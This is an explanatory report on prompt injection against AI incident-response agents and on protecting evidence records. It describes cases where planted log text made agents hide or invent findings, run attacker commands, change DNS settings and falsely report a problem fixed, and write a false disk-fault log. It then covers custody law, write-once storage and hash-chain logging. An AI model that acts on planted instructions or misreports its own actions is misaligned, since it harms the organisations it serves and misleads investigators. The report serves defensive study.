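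The required format may not be the only reason the attack failed under the strict prompt. That prompt also told the agent what to look for, including elevated privileges and odd file paths, while the casual one asked for a one-sentence impression. The planted text demanded a particular sentence that did not fit the required format. An attacker who knew the format could write text to suit it, which might work better. The 0% result also does not rule out occasional success, because a true success rate of about 6% could plausibly produce no successes in 50 trials.

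In these demonstrations, an agent withheld findings, invented findings and ran an attacker's commands. The demonstrations don't show it editing a case file, because Nakajima's tests ended with the agent's answer to the analyst or the commands it ran. Limiting the agent's role in Velociraptor stops the exploit attacks but doesn't stop attacks that make the agent withhold or invent findings.

### Summaries that leave out the attack

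Investigators often ask models to summarize logs, and Pandey and Bhujang found this more vulnerable to planted text than assigning a label. They tested gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on artificial logs in 48 conditions, which combined four kinds of planted text, four levels of defence and three tasks. Each condition had 120 malicious entries and 80 harmless ones. The table gives the attack success rate with no defence, and then the rate when the model was told that field values were untrusted and was limited to a fixed set of answers.

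| Planted text | Labelling entries | Writing summaries | Recommending a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt order to ignore earlier instructions | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 9% → 1% |
| False claim to speak for the security team | 68% → 33% | 49% → 24% | 34% → 20% |
| Imitation of the log's structure, with a forged verdict | 17% → 16% | 96% → 38% | 39% → 10% |
| Order disguised as encoded data | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

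Blunt orders never worked when the model had to label entries, whatever the defence. They sometimes worked in summaries, where their success rate reached 15% with a keyword filter in place. The forged verdicts were far more effective, affecting 96% of undefended summaries. Those summaries rarely called the activity benign outright. More often they left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. A program that searches case notes for false "benign" labels would therefore miss most of the affected summaries.

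Limiting the model's answer to fixed choices did not always help. When the planted text claimed to come from the security team, telling the model to distrust field values cut the attack's success rate for labelling from 68% to 15%, but adding fixed choices raised it to 33%. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that limiting the answer comes too late, after the false claim has affected how the model weighs the evidence. This is a reason for caution about Nakajima's better results with strict output.

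Pandey and Bhujang excluded agents that can use tools, delete evidence or change data in the SIEM. They tested only one model, and their results concern its output to an analyst.

A summary can also contain a specific false fact. LevelBlue published two demonstrations in September 2025 in which text in a web request or a login attempt made a model give the wrong source address for an attacker. A third demonstration, *Scenario 3*, used a failed Windows login to make the model report that the attempt came from a payroll workstation, which could send analysts to examine the wrong computer. The original log entries were still correct in all three. LevelBlue did not name the models or report how often the attacks failed, so these examples show only that the attack is possible.

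### From reading logs to taking action

Other experiments let agents act on what they read. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models in April 2026 as debugging agents, which read cloud logs to find and repair faults. Text planted in the logs presented harmful commands as routine repairs, sometimes with invented references to company procedures. The test harness recorded the commands but did not run them. Each model faced each of the 32 attacks five times.

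When the instructions allowed repairs, Llama 3.3 70B produced the attacker's exact command in 86% of trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 54%, GPT-4o in 53%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. When Shah told the models to report their findings without making repairs, Llama's rate fell to 30% and every other model's rate was below 2%.

A debugging agent can do useful work without changing anything, but an investigation agent has to write to the timeline and notes, so it would be difficult to instruct it not to make changes. Its instructions would instead need to distinguish proper entries from improper ones, and the attacker writes text to confuse that distinction.

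Shah's results also show that recognising an attack does not always prevent harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the injection in 72% of trials and never copied the attacker's command, but it issued another dangerous command in 19%. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and then issued the rest.

The Israeli start-up Tenet presented attacks on agents connected to three widely used services. It did so at DEF CON on 9 August 2026, after telling the companies in June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*. One of the attacks began with a web request that Cloudflare's firewall blocked. The firewall logged the request word for word, including text disguised as a security finding. When an analyst asked an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent changed the company's DNS settings,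 which direct its web and email traffic, to point to the attacker. The agent then reported the issue as resolved, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*.

That report matters especially for an incident record because it falsely describes the agent's own work. If the agent had saved it to a case, the next reader would have believed that someone had fixed a problem when the agent had created one. The agent needed only the permissions it already had, a point that IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) makes about the technique in general. Using those permissions for an attacker makes the agent a confused deputy.

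Tenet says the Cloudflare attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* adds that the agent was running Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same model that never produced the attacker's command in Shah's tests. Tenet also found at least 48 organisations with a similar, potentially vulnerable Cloudflare setup, but PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* says all the reported attacks took place in controlled laboratory tests.

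### The closest test to record tampering

Breitinger and colleagues came closest to showing an agent tamper with a record. They connected an agent to Autopsy, a program for examining disk images, through an MCP connector with 18 read-only tools. The agent could not save its findings with those tools, so the researchers added a second connector that could write to the examiner's working folder.

The disk image contained notes in which the attacker instructed any AI agent to write a log stating that the disk was faulty and that nobody should rely on data taken from it. The notes could not give a location for the log, because a suspect cannot know in advance how the examiner will arrange the folders. The agent found a location itself. It looked up which folders it could use, looked through them and saved the false log in one.

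If the working folder is part of the incident record, adding the false log was tampering. The log misstated the condition of the evidence, and a later reader could have mistaken it for the examiner's assessment. But the agent only added a file and did not edit or delete anything already there. The result also came from a single run with a small model, gemma-4-12b, and depended on a connector the examiner had chosen to add.

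In another run, the researchers planted text that directed the agent to contact an outside web address. Doing so could warn a suspect that an investigation was under way. The model's written reasoning included the possibility that this was an attack, but the agent contacted the address anyway. A defence that relied on the model detecting suspicious text would not have prevented this.

None of the other experiments in this section shows an agent altering or deleting existing evidence, case notes or logs, or documents a real incident of that kind. But there is evidence that attackers have begun to target AI analysts. Nakajima cites a malware sample that the security company Check Point described in 2025. It contained embedded text meant to make an AI system report that it had found no malware.

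### Reinfection through case notes

Once an attacker's text has entered the record, it can affect agents that never read the original artifact. Suppose the first agent copies the scheduled task's description from E1 into a note, as a careful investigator might. In the morning, a second agent opens the case to prepare a status report and reads the notes first, including the intruder's text. This agent may have different permissions, and it has more reason to trust the security team's own case file than a file from a compromised server.

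The attacker's text doesn't have to reach the second agent word for word. If the first agent accepts the claim about a backup test, it may write in its own words that the task is harmless. The second agent then reads what appears to be the first agent's own conclusion. A filter that searches for instructions will find nothing, because the note contains only a false statement.

Tenet demonstrated a similar attack using the error-tracking service Sentry. It planted a false error report containing a harmful fix, which Sentry's own AI agent, Seer, adopted as its finding. When a separate coding agent asked about the error, it received the fix from Seer and ran the attacker's program. The coding agent had no obvious sign that the advice came from an outsider.

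Dai and Guerra-Manzanares tested planted text in several kinds of security data, including alerts, tickets and the summaries that agents keep between steps. They gave agents pairs of cases that differed only in the planted text, and counted how often a model judged an alert's severity correctly without it but wrongly with it. Without defences, this happened in 19% to 25% of pairs, depending on the model. These figures combine several types of attack, so they do not isolate the effect of planted text in an agent's summaries. The researchers also planted the text themselves, so the test does not show how often an agent would copy it into a summary.

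The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) reports on an experiment by Anthropic and EPFL, a Swiss university, in which planted text spread between agents in a simulated team of six coding agents. It spread through each agent's instruction files, which the agents could edit and which carried over from one session to the next. Case notes are a weaker carrier because an agent reads them as data, not as part of its own instructions. But they persist similarly, and an agent will normally read them whenever it opens the case.

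### What newer models change

Many of these experiments used models that were already old or small when the results appeared. The best-known figures, such as the 96% for summaries and the 100% for hidden findings, come from gpt-4o-mini and qwen3-235B. More capable models generally resisted the attacks better. In the AIOpsDoom tests, the attack succeeded 96% of the time against GPT-4o and 84% against GPT-4.1. The two Claude models in Shah's tests resisted better still.

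Tenet's attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows the limits of that progress. The two tests differed in the harness, the task and the planted text, so the gap between 0% and 90% has several possible causes. One likely cause is that Shah used a fixed set of attacks, while Tenet designed its attack for a particular setup. In a separate laboratory test, Tenet had one AI agent write attacks against another. The attacking agent used each refusal to find wording that the target would accept, until an attack worked. An intruder who can study the same product in advance could refine attacks in the same way, so a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that the product is safe from a determined intruder.

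*StateFence*, published in November 2026, covers somewhat newer models. The 19% to 25% range for wrongly judged alerts came from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 Fast and Qwen3-32B, and the commercial models did little better than the much smaller Qwen. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares also tested GPT-5.4 on public security data with three existing defences. Planted text still turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 12.5% to 17% of pairs, depending on the defence. Their own defence, which uses different rules for each task, reduced this to about 5%.

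Developers have since released stronger models than any of these, so the exact rates may be out of date. The results still indicate that newer models are much better at rejecting obvious orders, but that plausible text written for a specific task still succeeded in 2026, sometimes at high rates. An investigation agent is particularly exposed to that kind of text because intruders have a strong motive to explain away what they did.

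### From these results to record tampering

The case for expecting record tampering combines results from different systems. It has five premises:

1. Intruders can put text where an investigation agent will read it.
2. That text can change what the agent reports.
3. Such text can also lead an agent to take actions that the attacker chose.
4. Some investigation agents have permission to change or delete parts of the incident record.
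5. An attacker's text can lead one of these agents to use that permission against the record.

Several independent groups have shown that intruders can plant text, change reports and trigger actions. The permissions also exist in current products. For example, the Boomi connector can delete cases and observables in TheHive. The last premise is the weakest because the only direct evidence for it is one run in which Breitinger and colleagues' agent added a false log but did not change the existing files.

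There are good reasons to think the premise is true. A call that edits a note reaches the harness as the same kind of message as a call that changes DNS settings. Editing notes is also part of the agent's normal work, so it should look less suspicious to the model than running an unknown program. Breitinger and colleagues' agent found the right folder without help, which suggests an attacker does not need to know how a team organises its cases.

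There are also reasons to doubt that planted text would get an agent to delete evidence. Deleting evidence during an investigation is unusual, so a model may detect an instruction to do it more readily than a false explanation. Some case software requires confirmation before a deletion. An intruder may also have only one chance, since a failed attempt could draw attention to the planted text.

The premise is therefore more convincing for some kinds of tampering than for others. A false note or timeline entry requires little beyond what the experiments have shown, because an agent that believes a false claim only has to save it as usual. A missing custody entry is also plausible, because planted text easily made agents leave things out of their reports. Rewriting an analyst's existing note requires the agent to overrule a person, which none of these experiments tested. Deleting E2 is the least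 certain, because it requires a tool call that serves no purpose in the investigation, and the attacker's text would have to give the agent a convincing reason to make it.

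## Chain of custody and the cost of breaking it

The chain of custody is the documented history of an item of evidence from its collection until someone relies on it. For physical evidence, this means sealed bags and signatures. Digital files need more, because anyone with access can copy or alter a file without leaving a visible mark.

### How custody works for a digital file

The chain of custody for a digital file also includes a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from the file's contents. With a modern method such as SHA-256, changing one character of the file gives a completely different fingerprint. Whoever collects the file records its hash immediately, then makes a working copy and leaves the original alone. Anyone who later transfers or accesses the file records that in the custody log. Before anyone relies on the file, they calculate the hash again and compare it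 with the first one.

The main standards largely agree on this procedure. In its *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (SP 800-86, 2006), the US standards agency NIST tells teams to log everyone who had custody of the evidence, what they did to it and when. It also tells teams to analyse only copies and to verify both the copy and the original. The international standard ISO/IEC 27037 (2012) sets minimum contents for the custody record, including who accessed the evidence, when and where, and why anyone checked it out. The record must also name the individual responsible for any unavoidable change to the evidence and give the justification. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), which writes guidance for forensic examiners, also recommends verifying acquired data with hashes.

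These documents assume that a person handles the evidence. An entry that names only an agent's service account identifies the software but not who gave it the task, so a useful entry should identify both.

A hash proves less for E2, the memory image, than for an ordinary file. Memory keeps changing while the tool copies it, so there is no fixed original to compare with the copy. The hash can show only that the image has not changed since capture. Under ISO/IEC 27037, which allows for this difficulty with running systems, the investigator should justify the method used.

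### What a missing entry leaves unproved

Suppose the agent handles E3, the firewall log, as follows. The third action never reaches the custody log.

| Time | Who | Action | Hash check | In the custody log? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 03:31 | Agent | Exports E3 from the firewall | First hash recorded | Yes |
| 03:36 | Agent | Makes a working copy | Matches | Yes |
| 03:44 | Agent | Copies E3 to another folder | None | No |
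| 09:10 | Analyst | Opens the working copy | Matches | Yes |
| Two months later | Outside examiner | Receives E3 from the case folder | Matches | Yes |

The final match is good evidence that the examiner has the same file the agent exported at 03:31. It does not show who could read the copy made at 03:44, or whether anyone edited that copy and used it for a report. If the company's insurer later receives a version of the firewall log with a different hash, nothing in the custody log will explain why.

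A matching hash also does not show that the export was complete. If the agent exported only the entries after 03:00, the hash of that partial log would still match.

The match is also useful as evidence only if the first hash is genuine. In the example case, the agent's account can write to both the artifact folder and the custody log, so it could replace E3 and then replace the recorded hash with one that matches. An opponent can raise this possibility without showing that it happened, and the missing entry is a reason to take it seriously. A copy of the first hash, stored where the agent cannot write, would show whether the recorded hash had been replaced.

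### What courts ask

In US federal courts, a party offering an item as evidence must first authenticate it. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901(a), the party must produce enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party claims. The federal judge who chairs the committee that proposes changes to these rules calls this a low standard (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

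Since December 2017, a written certificate from a qualified person has often been enough to authenticate electronic records without a live witness. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process or system that produces an accurate result, such as the firewall's own log. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, and the usual proof is a matching hash. An analyst who understood the export could sign such a certificate for E3, but the agent could not because it is not a person.

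Authenticating a record does not establish that its contents are true. The timeline that puts first access at 03:00 is authentic because it is the company's timeline, but that entry is false. As Furman notes, a certificate under Rule 902(13) leaves the other side free to object that the information is unreliable. The other side may also object to a timeline or note under the rules on hearsay, which restrict the use of statements made outside court, or the rules on expert opinion.

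A gap in the custody log normally affects how much weight the jury gives an item, not whether the judge admits it, as the US Supreme Court observed in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009). With a matching hash and a firewall administrator to explain the log, E3 would probably be admitted despite the missing entry. Exclusion becomes more likely if nobody recorded a hash at collection and the agent could have rewritten the file, because the company may then be unable to show even that E3 came from its firewall.

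### Proposed Rule 707

No federal rule of evidence deals specifically with AI output. If a human expert relies on an agent's analysis, Rule 702 requires the expert's methods to be reliable. The standard is less clear when a party offers the analysis without an expert, perhaps through an employee who typed the request but cannot explain how the agent works. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to that analysis too.

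The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. After mixed comments, the committee rewrote the proposal in May 2026 but declined to advance it. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all "machine-generated" evidence. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, and would require notice to the other side.

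Under the redraft, the agent's conclusion that the intruder entered with a stolen account would probably need an expert because it resembles an expert's opinion, while the firewall log would not, since it only records connections. The draft's explanatory note also suggests that judges consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. A company with an incomplete agent log would have trouble answering those questions.

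Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 may never take effect. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put its earliest possible effective date more than three years away. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by November 2026 officials were "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI evidence. For now, judges have to apply the existing rules to agents' work.

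### Whose intent counts when the agent deletes evidence

Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to keep. In US federal civil cases, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the penalties for spoliation of electronic information. Suppose planted text leads the agent to delete E2, and customers later sue the company over the stolen data.

Rule 37(e) applies only if the company should have kept E2 because it expected litigation, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace it. A theft of 40 GB makes a lawsuit foreseeable, at least once the team suspects that customer data was involved. E2 also cannot be replaced. If the agent had deleted E3 instead, the company could export it again while the firewall still held the entries, and the rule would not apply.

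It is harder to decide whether the company took reasonable steps. The official note to the 2015 version of the rule gives a malicious software attack on a storage system as an example of a loss outside a party's control, but adds that courts may need to assess how far the party knew about such risks and protected against them. The company could argue that an intruder deceived its agent. The customers could reply that the company had given the power to delete the only copy to software known to be vulnerable to planted text. That reply gets stronger as more demonstrations of these attacks become public.

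If the company failed to take reasonable steps to preserve E2 and its loss harmed the customers' case, the judge may order measures to repair the harm, such as letting both sides tell the jury about the deletion. The most severe penalties, including instructing the jury to presume that E2 was unfavourable to the company, require a finding that the company "acted with the intent to deprive" the customers of the use of E2.

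The person who wanted E2 gone was the intruder, who is not a party to this lawsuit. Criminal law has long held people responsible for crimes they trick an innocent person into committing, and the deceiver's guilty intent does not pass to the person deceived. By the same reasoning, the intruder's purpose should not become the company's merely because the company's agent carried it out.

Text that a model produces under an intruder's influence is poor evidence of what anyone at the company wanted. The customers might still argue that the agent itself had the intent, and its log could contain a sentence such as "remove the image so that nobody relies on it". If an employee had written that while doing their job, a court might well attribute the intent to the company. It also seems unfair for a company to escape the consequences of an act by delegating it to software, but a company can be responsible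 for careless delegation without having intended the result.

US Department of Justice guidance takes a similar view in criminal cases. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Attorney General Todd Blanche told prosecutors that unexpected behaviour by an AI system does not by itself create criminal liability, and that delegating a task to AI does not shield a company from it. Liability depends on whether the responsible people took part with the state of mind the offence requires, which for some offences includes wilful blindness. The guidance does not bind a judge applying Rule 37(e), but it suggests looking for intent among the people involved.

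On that approach, the deletion of E2 would usually be negligence at worst, and under the 2015 note even gross negligence is not enough for the most severe penalties. But if a manager saw the agent deleting evidence and let it continue because the loss was convenient, the intent would be the manager's.

A company that blames an intruder also has to make that explanation believable, because "the AI was tricked" is an attractive excuse for a deliberate deletion. Its best evidence would be E1 with the planted text and an agent log showing that the model read that text shortly before the deletion.

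### The Trojan horse defence

In a criminal trial, the accused could use the agent's weaknesses to challenge the whole investigation. An older version of this argument is the Trojan horse defence, in which the accused blames malicious software for what the computer records show. In 2003, a London jury acquitted Aaron Caffrey, a teenager charged over an attack that disrupted computers at the Port of Houston. Caffrey said others had taken control of his computer with a Trojan, a malicious program disguised as a harmless one. The prosecution's examiner found no trace of a Trojan, but Caffrey argued it could have deleted itself.

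If prosecutors charged a contractor with the intrusion in the example case, the defense lawyer could argue that the agent, not the contractor, produced the incriminating record. Unlike Caffrey's Trojan, the agent certainly existed. It had read hostile text, and its user account had permission to change the timeline, the labels and the files in the artifact folder. If the agent could also run commands on the server, the lawyer might suggest that it created some of the traces there.

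The prosecution's best answer is the order of events. The agent opened the case at 03:30, so it cannot have caused a logon that the SIEM received at 02:14. Its account could not write to the SIEM, so it could not have altered that record afterwards. The firewall's original entries would likewise show that the 03:05 transfer happened before the agent opened the case. Neither safeguard applies to timeline entries the agent wrote, so the prosecution should have a human examiner reconstruct the events from the original telemetry.

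The court might not let the lawyer rely on a general claim that AI agents are easy to fool. Furman cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019), in which an appeals court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. Here, the planted text in E1 would provide that connection.

Furman's committee has also drafted a Rule 901(c) for deepfakes, which are convincing fakes made with AI. The rule might cover a file that an agent had altered. A party alleging fabrication would first have to produce evidence of it. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. The committee is holding the draft in reserve because few such disputes have reached judges. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot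 AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced one.

### What SANS advises

Protocol SIFT is still at an initial research stage, and SANS says it is neither validated for forensic soundness nor admissible in court. Before courtroom use, it would need formal validation, a review of the documentation and scrutiny by other experts. Judges rule on individual items of evidence rather than software, so SANS's statement about admissibility is best read as a warning to users. An examiner who repeats the agent's analysis with established tools could still testify about the results.

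Lee, the project's creator, is more optimistic. He argues that Protocol SIFT's step-by-step log extends the chain of custody to the AI's reasoning, though he expects defence lawyers to dispute whether a model's confidence amounts to expert testimony. Such a log would help a court establish what the agent did, but it would not show that the agent was right or had not been manipulated.

SANS has also backed two sets of guidelines for using AI in investigations. Forensic Focus' *Digital Forensics Round-Up, September 02 2026* (2026) calls them DF+AI, for digital forensics, and IR+AI, for incident response. Heather Barnhart, a forensic examiner who leads the SANS forensics curriculum, developed them with colleagues. Both are advice for trained staff and have no legal force.

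The forensics framework follows SWGDE's phases of an investigation, from identifying evidence to reporting on it. According to Sleuth Kit Labs' *SANS vs SKL DFIR AI Frameworks*, it rates each phase as AI recommended, AI optional or AI never. Triage, the quick first look for leads, is rated "AI recommended". In Digital Forensics Now's *The AI Investigative Framework Interview with Heather Barnhart* (2026), recorded before the framework's release, Barnhart said that validation was "AI never", even if several models agreed on a finding. She put attribution, the judgement that a particular person did something, in the same category. She also said that a human had to validate every conclusion AI reached during analysis.

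Barnhart added two rules of her own that apply directly to tampering. Investigators should not use AI for any step they cannot undo, which would rule out letting an agent delete E2. They should also disclose the prompt and tool version behind any AI result they rely on, so that others can try to reproduce it.

The incident response framework applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, and Barnhart described an early version as "lighter and friendlier". She also repeated a comparison Kevin Ripa had made at a forensics conference the year before, that responders are like firefighters, who put out the fire and leave, while forensic examiners are like the investigators who arrive later to find out how it started. An investigation agent does both jobs on the same files. At 03:30 it is helping to stop an intruder, but the artifacts it collects may be the only ones an examiner sees. It should therefore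 follow the stricter forensic rules from the start when it collects or deletes evidence.

### Costs outside court

A damaged record can do harm long before a trial, or without one. The first harm is usually that the team contains the wrong systems. If E2 is missing, the team may clean one server and overlook others that the intruder reached. A false finding can lead the team to shut down healthy machines that the business needs.

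Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The notice has to describe what happened and, where possible, roughly how many people it affected. If the agent's summary calls the 40 GB transfer a backup test, the company may understate the breach or fail to report it. Companies can supply information in stages, so they can correct an early mistake. But they must also document the facts of each breach so that the regulator can check their compliance, and those facts are hard to document accurately from a record the agent has altered.

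Insurers also examine the record, because the cause of an intrusion can affect whether they pay. In 2022, the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack. Travelers said its investigation had shown that the company used multi-factor authentication, a second check at login, less widely than it had claimed in its application. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. No AI agent was involved, but the dispute shows how much can depend on an investigator's findings about a customer's systems. A company with an unreliable record will struggle to contest findings it believes are wrong.

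### How much custody an ordinary team needs

Most intrusions never lead to a trial, often because nobody identifies the intruder or the intruder is beyond the courts' reach, and many civil disputes settle. A small team has good reason to spend its first hour disconnecting a server instead of filling in forms. Requiring courtroom procedures for every suspicious email would also slow responses and encourage people to skip the procedures.

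A team rarely knows at the start which incidents will end in a dispute, and it cannot create a trustworthy custody history afterwards. NIST's guide advises preserving evidence by default when the need is unclear. The basic precautions for digital files take little effort, so an ordinary team can follow them in every case where it collects evidence. Software can calculate a hash at collection and save it outside the agent's reach, keep an untouched original, and write the custody entries automatically.

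The team can reserve the expensive work, such as a second examiner or a formal report, for cases that involve personal data, large losses, a suspected insider or a likely insurance claim. The theft of 40 GB in the example case justifies that work at least until the team knows what the files contained.

Teams that use agents have another reason to keep the agent log: investigators may ask about the agent's conduct as well as the intruder's. Robinson reports that Blanche's memorandum directs prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its AI did. It also tells them to ask whether zero data retention, under which the model's provider does not store prompts and outputs, was reasonable given the risks. The memorandum creates no new legal duty and does not prescribe a particular way of keeping records. A security team with zero data retention may hold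 the only copy of its agent log, and should preserve it as carefully as the evidence.

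## Append-only and tamper-evident evidence stores

An append-only store accepts new entries but prevents anyone from changing or removing existing ones, so E2 would survive if planted text led the agent to try to delete it. A tamper-evident log may sit on an ordinary disk where an administrator can alter anything, but a later check can reveal the alteration. The team needs at least this protection in case the agent changes the time of first access from 02:14 to 03:00.

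Cryptography alone can reveal tampering but not prevent it. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), Schneier and Kelsey point out that no cryptographic method can stop someone from deleting log entries. Preventing deletion requires a medium that nobody can overwrite, such as a writable CD or a paper printout. Clifford Stoll, who tracked an intruder through a laboratory's computers in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

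### Write-once storage

Cloud providers now offer similar protection in software, called write-once storage, which rejects requests to delete or overwrite a protected file. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that records AI agents' work as evidence and can store that evidence in write-once storage from Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

A retention lock blocks deletion until a set date. A legal hold lasts until someone removes it, so it suits evidence for a lawsuit of unknown length. The protections from Amazon and Google differ mainly in who can lift them early.

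| Protection | Who can lift it early |
|---|---|
| Amazon S3, governance mode | Any user with a special permission to bypass the lock |
| Amazon S3, compliance mode | No user, including the account's owner, short of closing the whole account |
| Amazon S3, legal hold | Any user with permission to set legal holds |
| Google Cloud, retention policy before locking | An administrator who can change the bucket's settings |
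| Google Cloud, retention policy after locking | Nobody; administrators can lengthen the period but not shorten it |
| Google Cloud, hold on a file | Any user with permission to update the file's settings |

Amazon's governance mode protects better against accidents than against a manipulated agent. If the agent uses an administrator's account that can bypass the lock, planted text could lead it to do so. Compliance mode removes that risk for E2, but it also prevents the team from undoing its own mistakes. A team that sets a retention period of ten years instead of one will have to pay to store a large memory image for all ten years.

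Legal holds are easier to lift than retention locks, so they work best on top of one. The company might lock E2 for a year when the agent collects it, add a hold if customers threaten to sue, and let only its lawyers remove holds.

Amazon's lock protects each version of a file but not the file's name. An agent with permission to upload files can upload a different memory image under the name E2, and anyone who requests E2 by name will receive the newer version. An ordinary delete request hides the file behind a marker but leaves the locked version in place. Analysts can recover the original in either case if they know to look for older versions, so the custody log should include the version number. Google's retention policy blocks both replacement and deletion.

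Outsiders also have to trust that the provider and the customer set this up correctly. In their slides for *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach raised this objection to the write-once appliances of the time, whose security depended on correct operation. An insurer that receives E3 from a locked bucket cannot tell from the file itself when the company turned on the lock, whereas a tamper-evident log gives the insurer something it can check.

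### The hash chain

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which each entry's fingerprint depends on the fingerprint before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || i || m_i)

Here m_i is the content of entry i, h_i is its fingerprint, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and the two bars join the pieces end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0.

This example uses a toy hash function that multiplies the previous fingerprint by three, adds the entry number and the time in the entry (02:14 counts as 214), and keeps the last three digits. With h_0 = 0, the first fingerprint is 0 + 1 + 330 = 331. The second is 993 + 2 + 214 = 1209, which shortens to 209.

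Suppose the case software keeps timeline and custody entries in one chained log, and the agent later changes entry 2 to 03:00.

| No. | Entry | Fingerprint when written | Fingerprint recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Case opened at 03:30 | 331 | 331 |
| 2 | First access at 02:14, changed to 03:00 | 209 | 295 |
| 3 | Scheduled task created at 02:21 | 851 | 109 |
| 4 | 40 GB transfer at 03:05 | 862 | 636 |
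| 5 | E2 deleted at 03:52 | 943 | 265 |

If the agent changes only the time, the check fails at entry 2, where the log contains 209 but the calculation gives 295. If the agent also replaces 209 with 295, entry 2 passes but the check fails at entry 3, where the log contains 851, calculated from the old fingerprint, but the new fingerprint gives 109. Each repair moves the failure down one entry. To remove it, the agent has to recalculate every fingerprint to the end of the log, which then ends in 265 instead of 943.

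With the toy function, anyone could also invent a different entry 2 that still gives 209, but nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-256.

The chain in this example is still vulnerable at its end, because no later fingerprint depends on entry 5. The agent can edit or remove that entry without disturbing the rest, and removing it would hide the deletion of E2. The agent could also cut off entries 3 to 5 together, and the remaining two would pass every check. *BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) explains why in describing the audit log of a system that screens genome-editing plans. Every opening stretch of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a truncated log looks the same as one that was always short.

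Whoever controls the whole log can rewrite it from any point and recalculate every later hash. SHA-256 is public and fast, so a program can do this quickly. A hash chain without further protection therefore reveals accidental damage and careless editing, but not changes made by someone who controls the log and understands how the chain works.

### Forward-secure keys

One way to detect rewritten entries is to have the logging program use a secret key to calculate a tag for each entry. The tag is a kind of fingerprint that nobody can produce without the key. But an intruder who takes over the logging machine will find the key there and can then rewrite old entries and give them valid tags.

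Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, addressed this by changing the key after every entry. The method, now called forward security, works as follows:

1. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start with the same secret key.
2. For each entry, the logging machine extends the hash chain and uses the current key to tag the new fingerprint.
3. It hashes the key to get the next one, A_(i+1) = H(A_i), and permanently erases the old key.

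Hashing works in only one direction, so an intruder who arrives after entry 5 finds the key for entry 6 but cannot work back to the key for entry 2. If the intruder changes entry 2, its tag will be invalid. The trusted machine still has the starting key and can calculate all the later keys to check the log.

Entries written after the takeover have no such protection, because the intruder then has the current key. Kelsey repeated this caveat years later in a message that Travis H. (2006) quotes on a cryptography mailing list. Likewise, an investigation agent that held the key would put valid tags on whatever the text in E1 led it to write, so the harness is a better place for the key.

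Forward security also leaves the end of an open log exposed. Ma and Tsudik analysed this weakness in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (2008) and called it the truncation attack. An intruder usually wants to remove the newest entries, since they record the break-in, and the older entries remain valid without them. The trusted machine cannot tell that entries are missing unless it knows how many to expect. Schneier and Kelsey's design protects a log once the logging machine has written a closing entry and erased the last key, but an investigation's log may stay open, and therefore exposed, for weeks.

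Ma and Tsudik found a second problem with checking such a log before the trusted machine has a full copy. A reader sends the trusted machine only the last fingerprint and its tag. An intruder who broke in at entry 5 can change entry 2, recalculate the later fingerprints and tag the newest one with the current key. That tag is valid, so the trusted machine approves the log. It detects the false tags in the middle only when it receives the whole log and checks every tag.

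One solution combines every new signature into a single running signature and erases the separate ones. An intruder cannot remove the last few entries without detection because that would require an earlier running signature, which no longer exists.

A truncation problem has also been reported in systemd, a core component of most Linux systems. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2023-31438* (2023), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, an attacker could truncate a sealed log in version 253 and then resume sealing without the integrity check showing an error. The developers reportedly denied that this was a security vulnerability.

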